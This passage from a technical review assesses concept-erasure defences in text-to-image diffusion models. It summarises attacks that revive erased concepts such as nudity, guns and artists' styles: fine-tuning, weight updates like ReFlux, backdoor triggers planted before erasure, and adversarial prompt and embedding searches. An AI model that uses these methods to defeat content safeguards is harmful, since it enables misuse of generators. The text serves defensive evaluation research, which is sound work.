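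Later experiments with other erasers and concepts used training data that really was unrelated. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns, Van Gogh's style and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the models for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, the share of plain prompts that produced a gun rose from 2 to 24 percent for ESD and from 0 to 14 percent for Co-Erasing. For Van Gogh's style, the share rose from 2 to 8 percent with both erasers.

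Adversarial prompts exposed more of the damage. Fine-tuning on images of a dog raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against Co-Erasing from 10 to 48 percent for guns and from 12 to 77 percent for nudity. But P4D's success rate against ESD for guns fell from 47 to 24 percent, so small differences in these tests probably mean little. Li and colleagues mention AdvUnlearn as an existing method but did not test it.

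### Receler is the exception

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) includes a fine-tuning test of a robust eraser. The researchers erased golf balls and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two variants of ESD, UCE and Receler. They then fine-tuned each model in ten stages, moving from concepts close to the erased one to more distant ones. They generated the training pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to reduce the risk of contamination. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of pictures and the CLIP score was close to the original model's.

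The ESD-u model could generate golf balls again after training on only 50 pictures. ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, took longer to regain golf balls and never regained Van Gogh by this standard. Receler regained neither concept. Recognition of Van Gogh stayed at 0 percent, but recognition of golf balls still rose from about 5 to 20 percent.

This is encouraging for Receler, but it's unclear how much its inner attack contributed, because the experiment has no version of Receler without adversarial training and ESD-x's results suggest that the location of the edit matters too. Erasers built as separate modules, like Receler, also offer little protection against anyone who has the weights and can detach the module. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes external modules generally as fragile in open-source settings.

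None of these fine-tuning studies tested RACE, RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO or AEGIS. AdvUnlearn could do well against fine-tuning simply because it edits the text encoder, which many fine-tuning methods don't change.

### Why a picture of a dog can undo an erasure

Fine-tuning and erasure change many of the same weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $h$ the gradient of the erasing loss. A fine-tuning step of size $r$ changes the erasing loss by roughly

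$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta-r g)-\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta)\;\approx\;-r\,g\cdot h$$

If $g\cdot h$ is negative, the two gradients conflict, and a step that makes the model better at drawing dogs also weakens the erasure. (Aladawi and colleagues print the opposite sign, but ordinary gradient descent requires the negative one.) This can happen even if the training pictures don't contain the concept, as long as training on them changes weights that the eraser also changed.

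Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that many erasers make such conflicts likely because their erasing loss has no stable minimum. A second loss, meant to preserve other content, also keeps the weights close to the original model's, so more training on ordinary pictures can pull them back. Their attack, DiMRA, trains the erased model on pictures that exclude the erased concept. It restored Van Gogh's style to a model from which SalUn had erased it.

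The formula supports part of this argument. At a minimum of the erasing loss, $h$ is zero, so a small fine-tuning step has almost no effect on the erasure. A long series of steps could still undo it, because the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from the minimum. But the argument doesn't fit ESD well. ESD has a fixed target, taken from a frozen copy of the model, and no loss for preserving other content, yet it lost its erasures about as badly as any method. The reason may be that ESD stops training too early.

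To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues propose DiMUM, which trains the model to memorise replacement pictures for the concept's name, a goal that training can reach. They report that it resists DiMRA better than earlier erasers. If they are right about the cause, AdvUnlearn might be vulnerable because its inner attack keeps changing the erasing task and its retained prompts hold it near the original model, but this is only a prediction.

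Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation in a much simpler model, whose denoiser is a single matrix with no response in the erased directions. They prove that the fine-tuning gradient in those directions has magnitude at least $2s_t\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $s_t$ is the amount of noise and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those used in fine-tuning. They conclude that if there is any overlap, some of the erased concept will inevitably return.

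The proof seems to support less than that. $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap, so it is zero if any fine-tuning direction has no overlap, and the bound is then vacuous. Also, changing the weights in the erased directions does not necessarily recreate the concept.

### Defences that anticipate fine-tuning

An inner attack that ignores changes to the weights can be extended to simulate them, as Gao and colleagues did in 2025 with meta-unlearning. According to Aladawi and colleagues, the method simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the eraser, so that an attempt to relearn the erased concept also destroys related harmless concepts. This makes the attack less useful, but it can also degrade the model for people who fine-tune it for legitimate reasons.

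Aladawi and colleagues offer projected gradient unlearning (PGU), an alternative that takes less compute, and apply it after erasure. They run the erased model on prompts for things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs when the concept is a golf ball, and find the main directions in which each layer's activity varies. They then train the model for another 100 steps, removing the part of each update that lies in those directions.

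They tested both defences on ESD-u. The table gives the highest percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept during fine-tuning.

| Concept | ESD-u | With PGU | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 71.4 | 28.6 | 35.2 |
| Golf ball | 75.0 | 40.0 | 22.5 |

Both defences helped a lot. PGU took about six minutes and meta-unlearning took two hours. The researchers conclude that PGU suits styles and meta-unlearning suits objects, but two concepts are too few to establish this. For Van Gogh, the two defences differed by less than seven points, although they fell on opposite sides of the 30 percent threshold.

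It's also unclear why PGU works. It restricts the defender's updates, but anyone who fine-tunes the model later can move the weights in any direction. The paper's claim of a guarantee therefore can't be right, and golf balls did return after fine-tuning. For ESD models, PGU's extra 100 steps continue the erasing loss, so some of the benefit may come from additional erasure. The ablation doesn't rule this out, because it varies how many directions PGU removes but includes no run that removes none. On Receler, PGU made no difference for Van Gogh, and recognition of golf balls peaked at 25 percent with PGU, compared with 20 percent without it.

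SHACE, the defence in *Erased but Recoverable*, instead controls which weights the eraser changes. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. SHACE finds 30 of the most stable heads and freezes them during erasure, so that erasure changes only the other weights. After DreamBooth training on the dog, plain prompts produced a gun 6 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the same eraser without frozen heads. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent.

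However, the choice of heads may matter less than Li and colleagues suggest. When they froze 30 random heads instead, plain prompts produced a gun only 4 percent of the time after fine-tuning. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 42 percent of the time against that version, but it had already succeeded 34 percent of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 10 percent with the stable heads frozen and 4 percent with none frozen. Freezing heads therefore weakened the original erasure, much more with random heads than with stable ones, but freezing almost any heads seems to have helped the remaining erasure survive fine-tuning.

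SHACE also held up under two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. SHACE has no inner attack, and Li and colleagues say it gives no general guarantee when someone deliberately trains on the erased concept.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) is meant to protect a model against malicious fine-tuning. It alternates between two kinds of update. One trains the denoiser normally on safe pictures. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, making the model worse at predicting noise in pictures of the unwanted concept and pushing its internal responses to those pictures towards random values. Changing the internal responses matters because a model can give bad outputs while its inner layers still hold information that fine-tuning could use.

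The GIFT paper tested its method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten art styles and explicit content. A model erased with ESD recovered Van Gogh's style within 100 steps of training on 20 of his pictures, about as easily as an unerased model would have learned it. This is weak evidence that the erased model had kept the style, because DreamBooth can teach a model a new dog from four pictures in 200 steps.

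GIFT prevented any Van Gogh-like output until about step 600 of fine-tuning. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a cat. An earlier defence, IMMA, blocked the style throughout but impaired the model's ability to learn harmless subjects more than GIFT did. GIFT handles one concept at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues accept that better fine-tuning methods might defeat it. They compared it only with ESD and IMMA, so it isn't known how a robust eraser would do under the same attack.

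### ReFlux is a weight attack

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares its ReFlux attack mostly with prompt attacks, but ReFlux changes the model's weights. It trains a low-rank update (a compact set of changes to existing weight matrices) for the text-processing layers of Flux.1 [dev]. The 3.57 MB update works for any prompt about the same concept.

ReFlux exploits a weakness the researchers found in Flux erasers, which mostly suppress the model's attention to the concept's words. The attack trains the model to attend to those words again and strengthens their effect on the predicted velocity. It also uses further loss terms to keep the image coherent.

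The researchers tested ReFlux on models erased with Ablating Concepts, ESD, EraseAnything, EAP, ConceptPrune and MACE. Against EraseAnything, an eraser designed for Flux, ReFlux raised the recognition rate for ten concepts such as soccer and cars from 25.4 to 95.3 percent. For Van Gogh, the rate rose from 2 to 28 percent, counting any image for which the style was among the classifier's top three predictions.

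Ring-A-Bell transfers poorly to Flux, as Jiang and colleagues say prompt attacks do, but UnlearnDiffAtk had a 92.8 percent success rate on the same objects erased with EraseAnything. ReFlux's clearer advantage is speed, since UnlearnDiffAtk needs over 20 minutes per prompt on Flux. ReFlux also makes concepts appear more often than they normally would. On the unerased model, it raised nudity detections from 44 to 100 percent of prompts, so its success rates don't measure only what erasure left behind. The experiments don't include RACE, Receler, RECE, AdvUnlearn or STEREO.

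### Triggers planted before erasure

An attacker can also change the weights before anyone erases the concept. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) describes an attacker who links a trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, to a concept and then releases the model. Someone else then erases the concept by name. The attack succeeds if the trigger still makes the model produce the concept.

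Their strongest version changes weights throughout the denoiser to reduce

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\text{trigger},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

This attack varies the weights to minimise the same kind of distance that AdvUnlearn's inner attack minimises by varying the input. Other versions of the attack change only the text encoder or the cross-attention layers, or add mislabelled pictures to the training data instead of changing the weights directly.

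The table shows how often (in percent) the trigger produced the erased concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The object classifier has ten classes, so chance is about 10 percent.

| Eraser | Objects: training data | Objects: text encoder | Objects: cross-attention | Objects: whole denoiser | Celebrities: whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 47.7 | 8.5 | 38.0 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| UCE | 83.8 | 9.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 82.5 |
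| RECE | 92.7 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 94.4 | 79.7 |
| Receler | 39.1 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 34.9 | 19.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.4 | 82.8 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 |

The robust erasers removed some triggers but not the strongest ones. RECE's inner attack found and disabled the triggers in the cross-attention layers, which UCE almost always missed, but it did not help against triggers spread across the denoiser. Receler resisted best overall, but even without a trigger, it reduced recognition of non-target celebrities from 91.6 to 67.4 percent.

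AdvUnlearn did worst when the trigger was in the text encoder, the part it trains. Such a trigger makes the encoder treat a meaningless string as the concept's name. Erasers that edit the denoiser still block it, because their edits stop the denoiser from generating what that name's embedding represents. AdvUnlearn doesn't edit the denoiser, so it lacks this protection. Its inner attack searches around the concept's name, so it is unlikely to try an unrelated string during training.

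For explicit content, the strongest triggers raised the number of detections across 931 prompts from 52 to 819 for RECE, from 34 to 131 for Receler and from 18 to 38 for AdvUnlearn.

These results are weak evidence of how much an eraser leaves behind in a clean model, because the attacker planted an extra way to generate the concept before erasure. They are more troubling as a test of which attacks adversarial training covers. The planted trigger is text that anyone can type, and the inner attacks used in training missed it.

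Triggers also survived on newer generators, but there is little evidence about robust erasers on those models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the strongest version of the attack succeeded 91.2 percent of the time against RECE, but Braun and colleagues couldn't get Receler or AdvUnlearn to work on that model. On Flux.1 [dev], they tested only ESD and UCE, and the triggers nearly tripled the number of explicit detections. A defender may be able to notice the tampering, because an existing detector that monitors the model's internal activity separated triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well.

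## Gradient masking, narrow coverage or general damage: what explains apparent robustness

AdvUnlearn resists short adversarial prefixes but not rewritten prompts, learned embeddings or inverted noise, and other robust erasers have similar gaps. So a low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is gone. It could also result from gradient masking, narrow coverage or general damage to the model.

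With gradient masking, inputs close to where the attack searches still produce the concept, but the gradients no longer lead the attack to them. With narrow coverage, the eraser has disabled the inputs in the region its inner attack searched, but inputs elsewhere still produce the concept. With general damage, the model has become bad at generating most things, including the concept.

These three explanations have different consequences for a defender. If masking is the cause, a better search for attacks will defeat the protection. If coverage is narrow, the protection does work against the attacks it covers, and widening the inner attack used in training might extend it. If the model is damaged, attacks do fail, but the low score is worthless to the defender because the model has lost general ability along with the concept.

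| What a tester tries | If gradients are masked | If coverage is narrow | If the model is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search without gradients, inside the region covered in training | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A search with gradients, outside that region | Fails if the masking extends there | Works | Mostly fails |
| Ordinary prompts for other things | Good pictures | Good pictures | Poor pictures |

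If the concept is really gone, every search for it fails and the model still generates good images of other things. More than one explanation can apply to the same erasure method.

### Signs of masking in image classifiers

Masking first became a problem in research on classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designers claimed white-box security without a proof, and seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of masking. These gradients can be missing or wrong because part of the computation isn't differentiable, random because the defence adds randomness, or unusable because the computation is very deep.

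None of these clearly applies to erased generators. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) links the problem of depth to defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. Image generation also runs a network this way, but UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and CCE avoid the problem because each gradient passes through the denoiser only once. Real tokens interrupt the gradients, but they do so on an unerased model too. The remaining possibility is that adversarial training flattens or bends the attack's loss around the concept's name, which would make the gradient there a poor guide.

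Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds inputs the gradient attack missed, a looser limit on how far the input can change doesn't help the attack, and attacks still fail with no limit at all. Researchers later began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the signs miss some cases, so a defence without them may still be masking its gradients.

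The failure of an unlimited attack is a less reliable sign of gradient masking in concept erasure than in classifiers. An unlimited attack on a classifier has to succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But if an eraser has really removed the concept of churches from a model, even an unlimited search over text vectors should fail to bring it back.

AdvUnlearn is an exception because it keeps the original denoiser. The original text encoder's vectors for "parachute" still produce parachutes on that denoiser, so an attack that supplies vectors directly to it can always succeed in principle. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with two losses. It succeeded at least 92 percent of the time for Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks and nudity, but at most 47 percent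 for parachutes. Against ESD, the same attack produced parachutes up to 99 percent of the time. An unconstrained gradient search can therefore fail more than half the time on an unedited denoiser, even though a solution exists.

### Black-box and white-box scores

The easiest sign of gradient masking to look for in published results is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Ablating Concepts clearly shows this sign in the nudity tests by Srivatsan and colleagues. Ring-A-Bell, which never uses the erased model, succeeded against it 89.47 percent of the time, compared with 25.80 percent for the white-box UnlearnDiffAtk. Adversarial training can't be the cause, because Ablating Concepts doesn't train against an attack. AdvUnlearn doesn't show the sign, since Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against it and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.40 percent of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk also did better than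 Ring-A-Bell against RACE, RECE and STEREO.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two attacks differ in much more than their access to the model. UnlearnDiffAtk only adds a prefix, while Ring-A-Bell writes a whole new prompt (16 tokens by default for nudity) and pushes it strongly towards the concept. Ablating Concepts trains on prompts that name the concept, so a prompt that evokes the concept without naming it might succeed just because training never covered it. Ring-A-Bell's failure against AdvUnlearn might only mean that its ready-made prompts were weak.

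Comparing scores from different papers is even riskier. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against Receler's erasure of churches was 50 percent in the AEGIS paper, 10 percent in the RECALL paper and 6 percent in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

Yin and colleagues' results for violence show a faint sign of gradient masking. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 79 percent of the time against RACE, compared with 75 percent for P4D and 68 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk. But the attacks ranked in the same order against plain ESD, at 88, 84 and 79 percent, so RACE's adversarial training probably didn't cause that ranking.

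A fairer comparison runs the same attack in both settings, as M-ErasureBench did with learned embeddings. Embeddings learned on Receler restored objects more than four times as often as embeddings learned on the original model. Receler's gradients evidently helped the attacker a lot, which is the opposite of what we would expect from gradient masking. Some masking could still be present, though, because a defence can combine masking with real robustness (*Defense Through Diverse Directions*, 2020).

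The best evidence for masking in AdvUnlearn comes from ReLAPSe, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, but narrow coverage would explain the result equally well. Without any gradients from the erased model, ReLAPSe restored churches in nearly every case, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses gradients, rarely did. This looks like a much stronger sign of masking than the result for Ablating Concepts. However, ReLAPSe can also change the whole prompt, which UnlearnDiffAtk cannot. To tell the two explanations apart, we need an attack that uses gradients to rewrite whole prompts.

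### A whole-prompt search that follows gradients

RECORD, by Beerens and colleagues, is such an attack. It needs the weights of both the erased and the original model, and it minimises essentially the same loss as P4D. It starts from random tokens and improves one position at a time. At each position, it averages the gradients for many random tokens, uses the average to pick promising candidates from the whole vocabulary, and measures the loss for each candidate. It keeps a new token only if it lowers the loss on a fixed set of noisy images.

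RECORD, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk were each given 64 tokens. Every attack produced 50 prompts per concept, and each prompt was used to generate ten images. All the models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and AdvUnlearn was the only robust eraser tested. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the concept.

| Eraser and input | Van Gogh | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
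| AdvUnlearn, prompt naming the concept | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 38.4 |
| AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| AdvUnlearn, P4D | 2.8 | 7.0 | 34.2 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| AdvUnlearn, RECORD | 33.0 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| ESD, RECORD | 64.0 | 75.2 | 38.8 | 44.6 | 70.6 |

For churches, RECORD succeeded eight times as often as P4D with nearly the same loss and the same number of tokens, so the difference must come from the search. RECORD uses AdvUnlearn's gradients to choose its candidates, so those gradients can't be useless. But RECORD averages many gradients and then checks the candidates directly, so it could succeed even if the gradient at any single point is unreliable.

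P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also did badly against plain ESD, where P4D produced churches in 24.6 percent of pictures and UnlearnDiffAtk in 4.8 percent. Adversarial training therefore doesn't explain most of their weakness in this experiment. The setup probably weakened them too, because UnlearnDiffAtk did much worse than no attack against SPM, an ordinary eraser. It produced churches in 22.8 percent of pictures, while just asking for a church worked 84.6 percent of the time. Against AdvUnlearn, RECORD itself barely did better than the plain prompt at producing nudity.

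Lengthening RECORD's prompts from 16 to 64 tokens raised its success rate against AdvUnlearn from 42.4 to 57.0 percent for churches and from 13.6 to 33.0 percent for Van Gogh, but lowered it from 63.8 to 50.0 percent for garbage trucks. The two increases fit the narrow-coverage explanation, because AdvUnlearn's inner attack changes a single vector and longer prompts go further beyond what it searched. But RECORD also makes more updates when the prompt is longer, which could also explain them.

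CCE's success against AdvUnlearn supports the same explanation. CCE has the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk, and its gradients also pass through the text encoder that AdvUnlearn trained, so if gradient masking were the main reason UnlearnDiffAtk failed, CCE should have done poorly too.

### How widespread the working embeddings are

Beerens and colleagues also examined where the embeddings that restore an erased concept lie. They optimised all the vectors that the denoiser receives, starting from many points. Some starting points came from adding random characters to a prompt for a Van Gogh painting, and others from random characters alone. Every region they sampled had a nearby embedding that made an ESD model generate images in Van Gogh's style. They report that other erased models behave the same way, but they show the analysis only for ESD.

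Searches that began near the Van Gogh prompt tended to move away from it, more so on the ESD model than on the unerased one. We would expect this if ESD had disabled only the area around the name. RECORD's prompts also stayed far from the Van Gogh prompt.

There are two reasons for caution. The published plots leave out failed searches, so they don't show how often a search fails. The unerased model also had working embeddings near every kind of starting point. A full prompt embedding contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and small changes to that many may be enough to steer almost any diffusion model towards almost any picture. Even so, if working embeddings are this common, an inner attack that stays close to the concept's name will miss most of them.

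The researchers then compared activity deep inside the denoiser as the models generated images. When RECORD's prompts restored Van Gogh's style in the erased models, this activity was about as far from the original model's Van Gogh activity as the activity for a sports car prompt was. With the plain Van Gogh prompt, the erased models' activity stayed much closer to the original, yet the style didn't appear. The denoiser can apparently produce the style in more than one way, which makes it harder for any eraser to cover them all.

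### Training against one-step attacks

The way an inner attack searches can itself cause masking. Zhang and colleagues also trained a fast version of AdvUnlearn, which replaces the 30 steps of the inner attack with one:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta_0+c)\big)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a random prefix, $c$ is the concept's name and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the attack's loss. Every number in the prefix moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that should lower the loss, according to the gradient at $\delta_0$.

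The step works well only if the loss is close to linear between $\delta_0$ and $\delta$. A model can therefore defeat this attack either by becoming robust or by bending the loss so that the step ends somewhere harmless. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks have sometimes done the latter, resisting one-step attacks almost perfectly but failing against attacks with more steps. This is why it's suspicious when one-step attacks beat iterative ones.

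AdvUnlearn's fast version didn't collapse like that. On nudity, the 40-step UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 41 of 142 prompts (28.87 percent) against the fast version, compared with 30 (21.13 percent) against the standard version. The fast version's rate is still far below ESD's 73 percent. The fast version cut training time per iteration from 79 to 12 seconds and made image quality only slightly worse.

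This is mildly reassuring, but masking can also defeat a 40-step attack. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a one-step attack works against either version, and that comparison would test directly for the sign of masking. AEGIS also trains against one-step attacks, so it needs the same check. Ring-A-Bell needs no gradients from AEGIS and still rarely succeeded against it, which is weak evidence against masking in AEGIS.

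RACE is a different case. Srivatsan and colleagues describe its training as single-step, but its inner attack takes ten steps.

### Whether the inner attack finds the concept

Coverage can be poor even near the concept's name if the inner attack relies on an inaccurate estimate of its loss. That loss is an average over many noise levels and random draws of noise, which would take too long to compute at every step. According to Yin and colleagues, AdvUnlearn estimates it from one new sample per step, while RACE uses the same sample for the whole search. They argue that vectors found from so few samples don't represent the concept well.

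To test this, they stopped ESD partway through erasing a concept and ran ten-step searches on the partially erased model. They then generated 100 pictures from the resulting vectors and used CLIP to score how well each matched a description of the concept.

| Search | Samples used | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new samples per step | 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 |
| One new sample per step | 10 | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 |
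| One sample throughout | 1 | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 |
| One sample throughout, with guidance | 1 | 26.69 | 23.42 | 24.08 |

More samples helped, though the differences for churches are small. The test also only approximates AdvUnlearn, whose inner attack takes more steps and minimises a different loss.

The last row shows the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose in their own eraser, S-GRACE. It adds a term to the inner attack's loss that keeps the learned vector $v$ similar to the concept's name $c$, as judged by the original text encoder $\mathcal T$:

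$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\text{sim}(\mathcal T(c),\mathcal T(v))\big]$$

S-GRACE then trains the text encoder to move these vectors away from the concept's original meaning. Erasing a concept uses 32 learned vectors and takes about four minutes.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on nudity 12.68 percent of the time against the full method and 73.94 percent of the time against the version trained without the guidance. Both versions used the same erasing step, so a poorly guided inner attack can leave a model with very little protection. Learning twice as many vectors in each round lowered the full method's rate only to 11.97 percent, a difference of one prompt.

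S-GRACE is still weak against CCE, which succeeded 59.86 percent of the time for nudity, compared with 57.75 percent against AdvUnlearn, 71.13 percent against RACE and 5.63 percent against STEREO in the same test. Better-targeted training therefore improved resistance to prompts but not to learned embeddings. Yin and colleagues think CCE succeeds because it uses far more samples. The guidance may also be part of the reason, since it keeps the training vectors close to the concept's name and so does not train against more distant ones. S-GRACE also roughly halved nudity on ordinary prompts in SDXL, a newer generator, but this test included no adversarial attack.

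Researchers also can't tell from a failed inner attack whether the concept was already erased or the search missed it. S-GRACE's learned vectors matched the concept poorly for both churches and illegal activity. For churches, the first two of four rounds had erased almost everything, so later searches had little left to find, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 4 percent of the time against the finished model. For illegal activity, the searches missed the concept from the start, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73 percent of the time.

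### Low scores from broken models

EraseDiff, which has no inner attack, had the lowest attack success rate of the nudity erasers in the AdvUnlearn paper, but it also badly damaged image generation. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 2.11 percent of the time, and its FID was 233, compared with 16.7 for the original model. The attack succeeded 7.04 percent of the time against ScissorHands, which also has no inner attack and had an FID of 128.5. Zhang and colleagues found that both models produced similar pictures whatever the prompt, and left them out of the main comparison.

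Less extreme damage is easier to miss from attack success rates alone. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk has a 6 percent success rate against both ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn, but ScissorHands has an FID of 68 and AdvUnlearn has an FID of 18. Yin and colleagues produced models they call "trivially robust" by removing parts of S-GRACE. When they removed either the term that keeps the replacement similar to the original concept or the prompts that protect other content, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but FID rose to around 90.

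General damage can't explain AdvUnlearn's apparent robustness, because the model's FID stays close to the original's. It may explain some of RACE's apparent robustness. In tests by Yin and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk got RACE to generate garbage trucks only 4 percent of the time, but RACE's FID was 26, compared with 14 for the original model.

A broken model may also be less safe than its score suggests. Beerens and colleagues attacked the ScissorHands models released by Zhang and colleagues. The model with nudity erased looked nearly useless with ordinary prompts, but it could still produce nudity. A plain prompt and UnlearnDiffAtk each succeeded 2 percent of the time and RECORD 21 percent, while directly optimised embeddings succeeded 83 to 88 percent of the time. STEREO's ruined first-stage model was similarly weak against CCE.

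ScissorHands resisted embeddings much better when erasing objects than when erasing nudity. The embeddings restored parachutes less than 5 percent of the time, even though the parachute model's FID of 55 was far better than the nudity model's. So the amount of general damage doesn't predict how well a model resists embeddings. The classifier may explain part of the difference, because it had only five options for nudity and about fifty for objects.

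### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study appears to have tested an erased image generator directly for gradient masking. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that researchers report robustness as attack success. A certificate would avoid the problem of gradient masking because it proves a limit on what any input in a region can do, without relying on a search for attacks. But according to the paper, earlier unlearning certificates guarantee that data has been removed, not that an attacker can't bring a concept back.

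A direct test could compare two searches for a five-token prefix, one that uses gradients and one that doesn't, with the same loss and the same number of generated images. The tester would run both on AdvUnlearn, a plain ESD model and the unerased model. If the search without gradients beats the gradient-based one only on AdvUnlearn, masking is the likely reason. If both fail with a prefix but succeed once they can rewrite the whole prompt, coverage is narrow. To check for damage, the tester would use the same attacks to look for something that nobody erased, such as a bicycle, starting from prompts that don't mention it. If an attack can't produce bicycles either, its failure to produce an erased object, such as a church, is little evidence of robust erasure.

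The tester could also measure the gradients themselves. For an embedding $c$, a direction $d$ and a step of size $s$, the ratio

$$r(s)=\frac{L(c+s\,d)-L(c)}{s\,\nabla L(c)\cdot d}$$

compares the actual change in the attack's loss $L$ with the change that the gradient predicts, using the same noise for both. If $r$ stays near 1 for steps of the size that attacks take, the gradient is accurate at that point. If it is much further from 1 on the robust eraser than on ESD, adversarial training has probably made the gradients less reliable. An accurate gradient can still lead to a dead end, so this measurement can't replace the paired searches.

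Prompts that are known to work would help show why an attack failed. ReLAPSe has already produced many for AdvUnlearn. A tester could compare UnlearnDiffAtk's loss on those prompts with its loss on the prompts it found itself. If the loss is lower on ReLAPSe's prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk's loss was a suitable objective, but its search failed to find prompts that scored low enough. If it isn't lower, the loss is a poor measure of whether a church will appear, and better gradients wouldn't have helped.

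## What a sound test of an eraser requires

An attack success rate measures how well one attack did. A defender needs to know how well the best possible attack would do with the same access, and a list of attacks can only give a lower bound on that:

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{attacks tried}}\text{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{all attacks}}\text{ASR}(a)$$

Testing more attacks can raise the highest success rate found against an eraser but never lower it. When AdvUnlearn was used to erase churches, the highest rate rose from below 10 percent with UnlearnDiffAtk to over 90 percent with ReLAPSe, which the UnlearnDiffAtk result gave no reason to expect.

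Fixed sets of prompts are the weakest kind of list. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, uses a ready-made set of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts as its nudity benchmark. Reusing prompts makes results easier to compare, but these prompts were not fitted to the model under test.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Researchers on image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. After stronger attacks broke one published defence after another, they began to expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence.

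In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs one designed by hand. They also warned that if the attack used in adversarial training doesn't reliably find bad inputs, the trained model won't resist stronger attacks.

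Concept erasure has few adaptive attacks in this sense. Pham and colleagues made one by rewriting the inversion loss to match Negative Prompt's guidance formula. ReLAPSe and RECORD were very effective against AdvUnlearn, but both are general-purpose attacks, as are the attacks on STEREO described so far. An adaptive attack on STEREO might look for embeddings far from those that STEREO's two training searches tend to find.

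### Why two papers disagree about AdvUnlearn

Even the same attack on the same eraser can give very different results in different papers. The table compares attack success rates for nudity, in percent, from the AdvUnlearn and STEREO papers. Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Test | Zhang and colleagues | Srivatsan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk, unerased model | 100 | 90.27 |
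| UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD | 73.24 | 43.15 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 3.40 |
| CCE, AdvUnlearn | 39.44 | 66.31 |

Both papers give the same settings for UnlearnDiffAtk (five added tokens, 50 noise levels, 40 iterations and a learning rate of 0.01), so the settings can't explain the gap. Chance can't explain it either. If the attack's true success rate were 21 percent, it would succeed on about 20 of 95 prompts, and the probability of it succeeding on as few as three or four would be far below one in a thousand.

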